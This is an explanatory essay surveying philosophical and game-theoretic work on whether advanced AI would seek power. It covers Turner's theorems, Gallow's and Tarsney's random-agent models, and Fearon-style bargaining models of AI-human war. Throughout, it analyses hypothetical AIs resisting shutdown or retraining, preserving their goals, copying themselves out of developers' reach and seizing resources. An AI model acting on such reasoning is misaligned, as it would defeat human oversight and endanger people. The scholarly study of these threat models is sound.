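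Amodei, who expects AI minds to be messy and unpredictable, puts more faith in training and wants a better science of giving models stable, decent characters. Carlsmith also places his hopes largely in training. In January 2026, Amodei argued for limited regulation, to be strengthened if stronger evidence of danger appeared. Harlan Stewart, in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, objected that this reverses the burden of proof, because the people building a dangerous technology should have to show that it won't destroy the world. By September, Franzen reports, Amodei was calling on companies and governments to cooperate to "pace" the most advanced AI, with more outside observers.

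Barnett and colleagues would mostly continue releasing systems and fixing what goes wrong. LeCun and Zador would focus more on weapons and on using taxes and spending to stop inequality from growing.

Some of these remedies conflict. A developer who plans to correct an AI by retraining it needs to be free to alter or delete it, and rights strong enough to reassure the AI might limit that freedom. A long halt would give researchers time to understand existing systems, but would deny them the newer ones that Barnett and colleagues expect them to learn from. Salib and Goldstein would restrict rights to "sufficiently capable" systems, which leaves room for retraining early on and bargaining later. Somebody would still have to decide when a system had become capable enough, and an AI that expected to gain property at that point, or expected its developers to delete it just before, would have a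 reason to influence the decision.

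## Does usefulness for most goals mean that AI would seek catastrophic power?

Treaties, property rights and long delays are ways of dealing with an AI that would otherwise take control. Whether anyone needs them depends partly on how much can be predicted from instrumental convergence. Money is useful to nearly everyone, yet few people rob banks for it and hardly anyone tries to conquer the world.

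Thorstad separates three claims about power and other widely useful things:

- Goal realisation: having them would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

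Many writers define instrumental convergence as goal realisation and then assume or argue that goal pursuit follows. Thorstad grants that money would serve many of his own goals. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Anyone arguing for goal pursuit therefore has to consider everything an agent cares about, including what it would have to sacrifice.

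Catastrophic goal pursuit adds a claim about how far an agent would pursue a goal. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he hopes his employer will pay him every month, but this threatens nobody. Most people don't seek world domination, and he thinks this is partly because they expect to fail but also because they find the prospect unappealing.

Defenders usually appeal to misalignment, as Carlsmith does, to explain why an AI would seek catastrophic power. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but this would be no cause for worry. A catastrophe requires an AI that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or one that values something else so highly that a feasible amount of it would outweigh the loss.

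Thorstad doesn't think known training failures come close to this. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. He expects this kind of error to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations. He also asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested giving every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

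The model's answer is evidence against the idea that an advanced AI would follow a badly worded instruction because it couldn't see the flaw. It is much weaker evidence about what such an AI would do, because the model gives up nothing by refusing a hypothetical plan.

### A theorem about staying switched on

Some researchers have looked for a proof that doesn't depend on how training goes wrong. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). Turner and colleagues studied options, whereas Benson-Tilsen and Soares divided their model world into regions and studied resources.

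They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in the branch of machine learning that trains agents with rewards. It contains a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ to the power *t*. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total discounted reward.

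Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on knowing the agent's rewards, so they compared each set of rewards with its permutations, which assign the same numbers to different states. They say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, for every set of rewards, at least as many of its permutations favour the first action as favour the second.

Suppose an agent can either shut down or move to one of three states in which it stays on, and must remain wherever it goes. The four states have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, in some order. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of the 24 possible orders, so shutting down is best in a quarter of them and staying on is best in the rest. Any four different numbers give the same result, simply because the agent is on in three of the states and off in one.

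Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state *s* as follows:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and E is an average over all the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only future reward. The fraction at the front turns this total into something like an average reward per step.

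If the rewards are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a position that lets the agent choose among *k* permanent end states has a power of *k*/(*k* + 1). That is 0.5 for one end state and 0.75 for three.

The general theorem compares two states by the futures an agent could reach from each. If relabelling the states turns every future available from *B* into one available from *A*, then *A* has at least as much power as *B* for most reward functions. A second theorem shows that an action leading to a larger set of futures in this sense is optimal at least as often as one leading to a smaller set, provided the agent can't reach either set by a different route. Shutdown usually appears in these models as one state with no exit, so actions that lead to it tend to be optimal less often than the alternatives.

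From this, Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents who value the future almost as much as the present would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They didn't prove the conjecture, and the argument for catastrophe depends on it much more than on the theorems about options.

### Dreamland

Thorstad tests the reasoning by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland.

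Suppose Dreamland has ten states and the three other end states remain. If the rewards are random, the best of the 13 states is in Dreamland about 77 percent of the time. Dreamland also has more power by the formula, about 0.91 compared with 0.75. But such counts are a poor guide to behaviour, because they imply that people could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland.

A defender could reply that an intelligent agent would see that the ten states were nearly identical and value them equally. They would then count as one, and the chance that Dreamland was best would fall back to one in four. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but he points out that it abandons the method of counting states. If ten states can count as one, then whether a model represents shutdown as one state or many no longer matters much.

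This objection undermines the proof but gives no reason to think AI is safer. A paperclip maximiser would avoid both Dreamland and shutdown, since neither produces paperclips. But we can predict that only because we know its goal concerns the outside world. Turner and colleagues were trying to reach a conclusion without knowing the agent's goal.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems concern the wrong part of the argument. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why it would try in the first place. In Turner's sense, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better placed to achieve its goals, and those goals could be to help humanity or save the whales. Disempowering people might even reduce an AI's options, because it would have fewer other agents to interact with.

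Thorstad's remaining objection is that the permutations of an agent's values are little evidence of how it will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped those numbers, he would rob her. If we added blackmail and murder to the list, most permutations of his values would favour some crime. But adding crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his actual values aren't a random choice among those permutations.

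Similarly, he argues, an AI that can learn values from reasonably well-chosen training wouldn't need much luck to prefer shutdown to harming humanity. The comparison is fair only if training shapes an AI's values about as reliably as upbringing shapes a decent person's, and MIRI denies that it does. Counting permutations can't settle that disagreement because the model leaves out training.

Turner has come to share some of these doubts. Richard Ngo had told him that it was a mistake to think about optimal policies at all, because an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be absurdly complex and require infinite computation. Turner at first defended his model as a useful simplification that could at least rule out some behaviour, just as someone who can't predict a chess master's opening can be sure that the master won't lose in two moves. He later wrote that Ngo had been right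 and that ignoring the advice had made his own work much less useful.

Turner also stopped treating rewards as a description of what an AI wants. In training, a reward changes the network so that some kinds of behaviour become more likely, and the finished system may not care about reward at all. He still thinks the theorems are interesting if we apply them to goals an agent uses in its own planning. Applying them this way would require evidence about what those goals are.

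### What random desires favour

Gallow concedes more to the case for convergence. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and grants that her desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He then asks whether rationality alone would make some of her choices more likely than chance. With three options, for instance, that would mean choosing one of them more than a third of the time.

Sia gives every possible history of the world a score. Gallow assumes that every history has the same expected score, that scores are equally likely to fall a given distance above or below the average, and that knowing some scores reveals nothing about the rest. A history includes what Sia does, so if she loves calculating pi, she might hate to interrupt her work to take apart humanity, even if that would give her more computing power later.

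When the agent makes a single decision between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one looks more useful to us. Gallow finds three biases when she has more options or makes several decisions in a row.

One bias is towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose one option has a certain result and two others each have four equally likely results. If Sia's scores for these results follow a bell curve, she chooses the certain option about 40 percent of the time and each of the others about 30 percent. An uncertain option's value is the average of four random scores, which is less likely than a single score to be very high or very low. The certain option is therefore the most likely to be her best, and also the most likely to be her worst.

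Sia is also biased towards keeping her current desires, as Bostrom expected. Suppose she can keep her desires and later choose tea or coffee, or adopt new desires that will make her choose tea. She changes her desires only if she prefers "change and have tea" to both "keep and have tea" and "keep and have coffee". If the scores she gives these three options come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time. This wouldn't hold in every case, since some agents can achieve their goals better by changing them, but Gallow expects similar reasoning to apply to many other decisions.

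The remaining bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. If someone offers Sia ten prizes, one a day, and lets her take only one, she takes the first only if she prefers it to all the others. She therefore waits nine times out of ten.

This bias can favour risking death, so it is not a bias towards survival. In Gallow's example, Sia can choose a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing allows more choices later, so if Sia settles on a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, other things being equal.

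Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources. He finds three other biases, but he doesn't think they make human extinction likely. An attempt to kill everyone could leave a lot to chance, because its result would depend on how people responded, although the world might become more predictable without them. Other agents also force decisions on Sia, so a world without them might offer her fewer choices.

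Even a real bias may have only a small effect. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either. Similarly, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but still be unlikely to exterminate humanity.

A reader of an early draft objected that Gallow's models left out the actions instrumental convergence is about, namely those that put an agent in a better position for later. None of his examples included an action like improving technology. The reader accepted that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, but argued that nearly all of the best plans could still begin by improving technology.

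A small example shows how both statements can be true. An agent has three turns to move a dial that starts at zero, and wants it to end on a particular setting between −10 and 10. It can move the dial by up to one place each turn, so it can reach seven of the 21 settings. If it spends the first turn building a tool, it can move the dial by up to five places on each of the other two and reach all 21. If every setting is equally likely to be the one it wants, no setting is favoured over the others, but the agent still needs the tool two times out of three, because 14 of the 21 settings are out of reach without it.

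Gallow replied that two of his biases conflict in such cases. One favours plans that begin by gaining power, because there are more of them, but the other may count against those plans, because they may leave more to chance. He didn't know which effect would be stronger in the reader's more complicated example. The reader answered that making the world predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same would remove both effects, but power would still be useful because each action would do more.

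Much of this dispute depends on what the random desires are about. In the dial example, the agent cares only where the dial stops. Gallow's Sia can care just as much about whether she built the tool. If she gives a separate random score to every complete history, only the numbers of histories with and without the tool matter, not how far the dial can turn.

The reader's assumption fits most ordinary goals better. Someone who wants a warm house usually wants it whether the heat comes from gas or electricity, and doesn't give every sequence of events an unrelated score. But people do care about some means, and Carlsmith hopes AI systems will too. An agent that hates stealing might not take the tool if it belongs to someone else.

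### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney also begins with ignorance about an agent's goals, but he finds more truth in the thesis. His agent moves through a finite decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points, the branch is random at others, and every path ends in an outcome. A strategy gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. An agent is more powerful if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

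Tarsney's "random agent" maximises expected utility with a randomly generated utility function. He requires only that the method of generating the function treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of preferences and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. He defines three strengths of convergence, in which a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, more likely to choose it, or almost certain to choose it.

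He then compares four ways of saying that one position gives an agent more power than another.

| What the more powerful position offers | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and others besides | More likely than not |
| Every lottery the other position offers, with room to adjust each one in any direction | Almost certain |
| A matching set of lotteries over different outcomes, and others besides | At least as likely as not |
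| A matching set over different outcomes, with room to adjust each one in any direction | More likely than not |

The second row describes something like a general-purpose resource. Suppose the weaker position gives each of three outcomes a one-third chance. The stronger position lets the agent raise any one outcome's chance to 40 percent, leaving 30 percent for each of the others. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will want the stronger position.

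The result in the third row is weaker because extra options may be useless to the agents who would need persuading. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes. If the agent goes up, the first, second and third outcomes have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If it goes down, it can choose between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

Going down offers more power by this definition because it gives the agent a choice of two lotteries: the upper lottery with its first two outcomes swapped, and one other. But an agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and down if it has the opposite preference. The additional lottery makes going down better only for agents that would have gone down anyway, so a random agent is equally likely to go either way.

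Gallow warns that results like these can become trivial. If "power" just means being able to pursue one's goals at no cost, then it is useful, but so is the ability to dance the Macarena at no cost. Tarsney replies that his first two results also have implications for risk. An agent will sometimes accept a small chance of a bad outcome to reach a more powerful position, and will always do so if the position has the advantage in the second row and the chance is small enough.

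Tarsney's results also give some support to the idea that an agent would prefer to survive and to gain information. A dead agent gets a single lottery over outcomes, and a living agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing, so survival normally adds options. An agent can always ignore free information, so receiving it never takes an option away.

This seems to conflict with Gallow's finding about survival because the two philosophers describe outcomes differently. Tarsney assumes that a surviving agent can bring about any outcome that its death would. Gallow counts dying and surviving without doing anything as different outcomes, so Sia might prefer to die. Gallow's approach allows for more kinds of desire, but Tarsney's better fits the paperclip maximiser, which cares about its own existence only if that affects the number of paperclips.

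Real choices usually gain some options and lose others, and we can't always say which position is more powerful. Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible position can predict a random agent's choices, even in the weakest of his three senses. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving equal chances of the other three. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

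An agent that is easy to please might value three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position, by ruling out the bad outcome, but only 5/6 from the second, by making one of the good ones more likely. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. It gets 1/3 from the first position and 1/2 from the second. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't predict which position a random agent would choose.

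The problem largely disappears when an agent can gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Suppose a third position gives the agent's chosen outcome a probability of 97 percent and each of the others 1 percent. The hard-to-please agent gets 0.97, and the easy-to-please agent gets 0.99, almost as much as it could get anywhere. Tarsney concludes that most expected-utility maximisers would find such power tempting, unless their prospects were already very good without it or seeking it had serious drawbacks.

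The easy-to-please agent shows why he needs those exceptions. It can already get everything it wants by ruling out one bad outcome, so it has no reason to take even a small risk to control everything else. The exceptions would apply more often in a world with many powerful agents, because no agent could expect near-absolute power, and trying to gain more power could be dangerous or keep an agent from doing other things it valued.

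An agent might also dislike seeking power, apart from how it affects the agent's other goals. Tarsney notes that if we know nothing about an agent's desires, we should expect a dislike of power to be as common as a liking for it. Such agents might still choose power more often than not. But developers try to make the dislike more common, so the assumption that we know nothing may not fit the systems they build.

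One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings just by suggesting some. Each has absolute power, as Tarsney defines it, without taking any from the others. Power leads to conflict when agents want different things and refuse to give way. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power would also mean disempowering others.

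### Enough money for chewing gum

Another objection is that "useful for a goal" can mean different things. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that an action makes a goal more likely only in comparison with some other action. In his example, Brett would achieve almost any goal more reliably by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. That is no reason to fear Brett, because he will rarely have to choose between the two.

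The same applies to seeking extreme amounts of resources. This would help with most goals more than seeking none, but an AI that could also seek a moderate amount wouldn't be limited to those two options. Sharadin denies that extreme amounts are better than moderate ones for most goals. A million dollars is no more useful than one dollar for buying a stick of gum, and having a million would defeat the goal of being middle class.

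Soares's cauldron example partly answers the gum example, since a machine whose only goal was to get the gum could spend the spare money on guarding against robbery or a closed shop. As with the cauldron, a small penalty for effort would remove the incentive to do so.

Sharadin accepts for the sake of argument that open-ended goals are different. An AI calculating the digits of pi could always use more computers, and he agrees that such an AI would be frightening if seeking extreme resources served its goal. But he sees no reason to think that most superintelligent agents would have open-ended goals. He also distinguishes having resources from seeking them. He would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Trying to acquire a vast amount is harder than trying for a modest one, and failure can do more damage.

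A separate dispute concerns whether rational agents must protect their goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that they need not. In their view, instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable steps towards the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning it doesn't violate this requirement. Instrumental rationality doesn't settle whether the agent had a good reason to abandon the goal, because that is a question about which ends to choose.

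On the LessWrong page for *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a commenter thought the dispute was about words. The commenter feared agents whose desire for something incompatible with human values is like Gandhi's desire to avoid murder. The commenter seems right about the murder pill, which would make Gandhi want to kill, since refusing it is an ordinary means to a goal he has now. The timing problem is more serious for an agent that wants to achieve a goal only as long as it has that goal.

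Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon challenged the orthogonality thesis, or at least its role in the argument, in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021). They argued that people use "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will surpass humans and escape their control requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. The claim that intelligence can accompany any goal is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a goal. If the argument switches between these senses, its conclusion doesn't follow.

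Bostrom avoids the ambiguity because his definition of intelligence covers only the instrumental kind. That leaves open whether a system could have enough of it to defeat humanity without also being able to question its own goals. It might be able to break into computers or design weapons without that ability. Even if it could question its goals, it might decide to keep them. Müller and Cannon themselves think AI with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

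### How the results affect the two pictures

Tarsney's work gives the most support to the picture of an indifferent optimiser. That picture already assumes that the AI has a decisive strategic advantage, which would put near-absolute power within its reach. The AI's goal is also usually open-ended, so it would still have a use for the resources that a gum buyer could ignore, and it could take them with little risk. Müller and Cannon's objection matters more here than for rivals, because this picture combines enormous intelligence with a goal that looks senseless to us.

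Turner's theorem and the bias towards keeping desires that Gallow identifies are more relevant to rival agents, whose conflict with people may begin over an off-switch or a plan to retrain them. But they give only modest support for this scenario. Dreamland shows that the theorem depends heavily on how we describe shutdown, and if the timing problem were a sound objection, rational agents would have less reason to resist retraining. An AI could also want to stay on and keep its goals without wanting to control anybody.

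Thorstad's objections are a problem for both pictures, since an AI that values power may still be unwilling to permanently disempower humanity to get it. Someone who expects extinction can try to answer the objections with evidence that training produces AI with open-ended goals and little concern for people. Someone who expects a takeover by rivals also needs evidence about the rivals' goals, and must explain why they would fight people they could trade with.

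## When would an AI take from humans and when would it trade?

War destroys some of what both sides are fighting over. If two rivals could foresee how a war would end, both would do better to agree on a similar result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that an explanation of a war must therefore show why the two sides couldn't find a deal that both preferred, as well as what each had to gain from fighting. Anyone who predicts that AI agents will fight humans must also explain why they couldn't find such a deal.

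Fearon's model also helps to test the idea that an indifferent optimiser and a rival agent may differ more in strength than in goals.

### Dividing a stake of 100

Suppose an AI and humanity both want all of some resource, and the whole of it is worth 100 to each. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability *p*. Fighting costs the AI *a* and costs humans *h*, whoever wins. The AI then expects 100*p* − *a* from a war, and humans expect 100(1 − *p*) − *h*. Both sides prefer peace if the AI's share, *x*, lies in this range:

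100*p* − *a* < *x* < 100*p* + *h*

Suppose an AI and humans are in dispute over resources worth 100. If they fight, each side has an even chance of winning everything, and each loses 10 in the fighting. Each side then expects 40 from a war, so both would do better with any split that gives the AI between 40 and 60. The range is 20 wide because a war would waste 20 in total.

Now suppose the AI would win 99 times in 100, and fighting would set it back only 1. It expects 98 from a war and won't accept less in a deal, so humans can keep at most 2 of the 100 at stake. They might have to settle for even less, since fighting would leave them worse off than accepting almost any offer.

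| AI's chance of winning | Cost of war to the AI | Least the AI will accept | Most humans can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| 80% | 5 | 75 | 25 |
| 99% | 1 | 98 | 2 |

The last column is humanity's chance of winning, as a percentage, plus the damage a war would do to the AI. As the gap in power grows, both numbers shrink, and the rival's terms approach what an indifferent optimiser would take. The AI in the bottom row cares no more about people than a paperclip maximiser does. It leaves them 2 because it would lose more than it gained by taking the rest. How bad this would be depends on what is being divided. Two percent of a galaxy is enormous wealth, but most people would starve on two percent of the world's farmland.

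An AI's motives still matter because they affect how bad a war would be for it. If an AI hated killing so much that fighting a war was as bad for it as losing 50 percent of what was at stake, it would accept a 49 percent share even with a 99 percent chance of winning. The two pictures lead to the same conclusion only because the AI has no such reluctance in either.

The result also depends on whether a stronger AI could win without destroying much. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein uses a version of the model in which war destroys a fixed share of everything. If that share is 20 percent, an AI with a 99 percent chance of winning expects to get about 79 percent of the original total from a war, so it could do as well by making a deal that leaves humans up to about 21 percent. But Goldstein limits his analysis to AI of roughly human ability. He thinks we can learn nothing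 from bargaining models about extreme differences in power, such as the one between a person and the ant-hill they step on.

### Why the two sides might fight anyway

A bargain that both sides prefer to war nearly always exists in this model, but they may still fail to reach it. One obstacle is disagreement about who would win. Suppose each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, and each would still lose 10 from the fighting itself. Each then expects 60 from war, and no division of 100 gives 60 to both.

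An AI and humans could tell each other how strong they are, but each has a reason to exaggerate, and revealing a real strength can destroy it. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win and refused to make real concessions. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan knew far more about Russia's forces than Russia knew about Japan's, but telling Russia how it planned to win would have helped Russia stop it. An AI that had found a flaw in the software controlling power stations would be in a similar position, because people could repair the flaw once the AI revealed it.

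Goldstein expects this kind of disagreement to be unusually common between AI and humans. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test, and there has never been a war between AI and humans to learn from. AI systems and people may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Some people may keep assuming that AI will always be docile, and so see no reason to bargain.

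Humans and an AI might also fail to trade because neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon describes two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can rely on a truce. Meeting repeatedly doesn't solve the problem, because a single betrayal would kill the one who trusted the other.

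A large enough advantage from striking first has the same effect. If whoever attacks first wins 65 percent of the time, and each side loses 10 by fighting, then each needs at least 55 of the 100 at stake to accept peace, and they can't both get that. Fearon doubts that this alone has often caused wars between states. European leaders in 1914 thought striking first mattered a great deal, but their countries had already been living in peace with the same weapons. The advantage might be larger between an AI and its developer, since the developer can delete the AI before it acts, and the AI might copy itself out of reach before the developer does.

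It is also hard for two sides to trust each other when one is growing stronger. Suppose humans and an AI have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year, and whoever wins a war this year takes all 200. The AI has a 30 percent chance of winning a war now but will have a 90 percent chance next year, and each side loses 10 units if they fight.

- If humans fight now, they expect 70 percent of 200, minus 10, which is 130.
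- If they wait, the AI will accept nothing below 80 next year. Humans can get at most 100 now and 20 later, which is 120.

So humans do better to attack, even if the AI offers them everything this year. Both sides would prefer to war a peace in which humans got 100 this year and 40 next year. But humans have no reason to believe the AI would accept 60 next year, when it could expect 80 from fighting. If the AI's chance of winning were going to rise only to 60 percent, humans could keep up to 50 next year and a deal would be possible. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) likewise found that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to fail.

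AI may produce such shifts. Goldstein points out that systems improve as developers give them more data and computing power, that new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and that AI could speed up its own development. He recommends limiting how quickly AI capabilities grow, partly so that humans and AI can make credible promises.

Instrumental convergence makes the problem worse, because several of the things it predicts an AI will want are sources of power. An AI that agrees to keep a working off-switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, and humans become weaker if they agree to let it improve itself. Two sides can split a sum of money and stay roughly as strong as before, but Goldstein sees no obvious compromise of that kind over self-improvement.

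The two sides might also want something that can't be divided. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war in principle but doubts that it often does, since one side can usually compensate the other with money or concessions elsewhere. Powell showed that a range of acceptable bargains exists even when the stake is indivisible, because the two sides could draw lots with the same odds as a war and avoid its costs. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to decide who gets a building contract. But it is hard to get the loser to accept the result, which is again a problem of trust. A lottery for control of an AI's off-switch would be fair, but if the AI lost, it would have as much reason to resist as it did before the draw.

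### A prisoner's dilemma and a way out

Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property and make contracts is an attempt to solve the problem of trust. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, begin with the legal position of an AI today, which is that of a piece of company property. If its goals differ somewhat from its owner's, the owner has every reason to retrain or replace it, and the police and courts will take the owner's side. An AI that foresees this has reason to act against all of them. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with the following payoffs:

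| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

For humans, "attack" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by leaving them alone. If humans leave it alone, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone.

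The order of the payoffs matters, but their exact values don't. If a surprise attack were worth only 2,500, neither side would want to break the peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other models are possible and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to escape. Their table therefore shows what could go wrong under certain assumptions, but isn't evidence that those assumptions are true.

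Salib and Goldstein think that giving AI systems a right not to be deleted would be a fragile remedy, since whatever the AI gains from it, humans lose. Suppose a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. To make submission better for the AI than fighting, humans would have to leave it more than 1,000, which leaves them less than 2,999. They would do better to leave the AI alone and get 3,000, but then the AI would attack. The AI would also know that humans might later take the right back.

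Unlike taking, trade benefits both sides. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the contract. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because no court would survive a successful attack. But Salib and Goldstein argue that small contracts can protect peace by making it valuable. In their model, each side gains 3 from every exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by a surprise attack.

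This calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but that isn't always true. If each exchange is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series adds up to only 3,000, so trade never becomes worth more than an attack. For trade to be worth more in their example, the loss from one exchange to the next has to be less than 0.06 percent. An AI with very long-term goals might be that patient, and millions of exchanges could take place at once, so this objection doesn't defeat their argument. But trade would have to provide a lot of value early on to prevent an attack.

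Even if trade is worth more than a surprise attack, peace isn't guaranteed. Each side wants to trade as long as the other does, but wants to attack if it expects an attack. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total. By the payoffs in the table, a side should keep trading only if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is below 50 percent. If trade is worth 5,001, the chance has to be below about 0.1 percent. If it is worth 15,000, the chance only has to be below about 91 percent.

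Fearon thinks two states in this position could easily solve the problem by talking. His gunslingers couldn't, because each had less to gain from the other's company than from killing him safely. Salib and Goldstein hope that trade between humans and AIs would change this, and that legal rights would show an AI that humans intended to cooperate.

Goldstein is more worried about what would happen if humans and an AI began fighting. Human enemies often limit a war by respecting boundaries that both recognise, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians. Each side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. An AI may have no cities or civilians to protect, and its data centres may be inside human cities. The two sides would then find it much harder to agree on limits.

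### Would it be worth trading with people?

People who doubt that AI would attack often point out that theft is rarely the best way to get rich. Most people work and pay for what they want, even though their goals conflict enough that they need criminal law. The legal system lets them get much of what they want without fighting, and an AI that wanted resources could use it too. As AI systems became more capable, the police and courts could also use AI, which might help the law keep up.

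This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that an AI that wants resources will steal them. There is also some evidence that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between them today. But law restrains people partly because hardly anyone is strong enough to defy everyone else. The traders in those cities were also all human, and each group needed things the other could provide.

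An AI might be better than people at everything and still gain from hiring them. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. Economists say the accountant has a comparative advantage at tax returns. Similarly, an AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to look after its computers, so that it could use all its computing power to find primes.

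A large difference in strength doesn't always rule out trade. Some small fish swim safely into the mouths of predators to clean their teeth. The predator could swallow them, but it gets more from the cleaning than from the meal.

However, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people could live on what they earned. Salib and Goldstein explain that the result depends on what the AI is short of. People don't need advanced computer chips to survive, so an AI that was short of chips could hire people and pay them in something else. But people do need energy. If the AI was short of energy and could do the same work with less of it than people, its best plan would be to take over the power supply and, in their words, "let humans starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might solve its energy shortage by building fusion reactors, but taking the existing supply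 first might be quicker.

States are another example of rivals that don't inevitably destroy one another. Rory Svarc raised this as an objection to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's work on how humanity might survive AI. In their reply to critics, the three are sympathetic but think the comparison has two weaknesses. First, states deter one another because each can do the other serious harm, whereas humans might be unable to seriously harm a superintelligence. Second, they are considering a period of thousands of years, over which they think states could well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

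Cappelen and colleagues add that a desire to survive is more likely to lead AI systems to violence if people constantly delete them, replace them and take everything they produce. In terms of the model, an AI would take large risks to escape a peace in which its share is close to zero.

### Takeovers that are nearly sure to succeed

In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith distinguished takeovers that an AI could be nearly sure of winning from those that might well fail. In the second case, the AI's decision depends much more on what it stands to lose. If obeying the law is worth 60 out of 100 to an AI, it would gamble on a takeover with no other drawbacks only if it thought its chance of success was above 60 percent. If it is 99 percent sure of success, it will reject any offer below 99.

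The distinction also affects how much it helps if an AI is easy to please. Suppose an AI's satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, so that 25 units give it half as much satisfaction as all 100. If it had even odds of winning a war, and fighting would lose it a tenth of the satisfaction it would get from having everything, it would settle for as little as 16 units. With a 99 percent chance of winning and a loss of a hundredth, it would insist on 96. Being easy to please therefore makes peace much easier when a takeover is risky, but offers almost no protection when a takeover is nearly certain to work. This is close to Tarsney's conclusion that near-absolute power tempts even agents that don't need much of it.

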